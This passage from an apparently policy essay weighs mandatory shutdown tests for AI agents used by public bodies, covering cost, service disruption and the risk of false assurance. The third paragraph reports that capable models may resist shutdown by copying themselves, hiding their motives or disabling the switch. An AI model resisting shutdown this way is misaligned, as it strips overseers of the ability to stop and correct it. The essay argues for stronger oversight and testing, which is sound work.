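Cost is a fair objection when the duty covers too much. If a full drill takes eight people four hours, five drills a year would take 160 hours, about a month of one employee's time. The invented agency, which sends out 540,000 in refunds, can spare that time. A small council whose agent only flags blurred photographs on bus-pass applications would gain much less from the drills. Paul's worry about kill switches spreading through ordinary software applies most strongly to agents like this one. A sensible rule would cover only agents that can spend money, change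 records or affect someone's rights. Councils with the same supplier could also share its technical test results, leaving each to test its own staff, access and fallback.

Disruption from shutdown tests is a greater problem for developers than for deployers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about the continuity of businesses that rely on these models. Switching off a widely used model as a test could interrupt hospitals and benefits offices at once. A developer could instead shut down a copy of the system, or cut off a small group of consenting customers, but neither test would prove that a complete shutdown works. The invented agency, by contrast, loses little from an hour's stop. If an agency says it can't stop its agent for an hour, its fallback is probably inadequate.

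The hardest objection to answer is that shutdown tests can give false assurance. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* points out that capable models may resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. A shutdown mechanism that passed an easy test might make officials more willing to give such a model wide powers. Mandatory tests could make this worse if staff prepared for the same announced drill each year and the law required only that they pass.

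That objection applies more to certificates than to testing. A rule could require the public body to report what it tested, how long the stop took, what kept running and which model was in use, and to treat the result as expired after a significant change. It could also require some tests that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as checking whether the payment system refuses a cancelled token. An official who read "8 minutes 10 seconds, one sub-agent missed" would be less likely to feel falsely assured than one who read "compliant".

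On balance, the case for mandatory shutdown tests is stronger for public bodies that give agents consequential powers than for every company that sells an AI model. Governments can act without waiting for Congress or for December 2027. A finance ministry could refuse to fund such an agent, or an agency's board could refuse to renew the agent's charter, until someone outside the team had seen the shutdown work.
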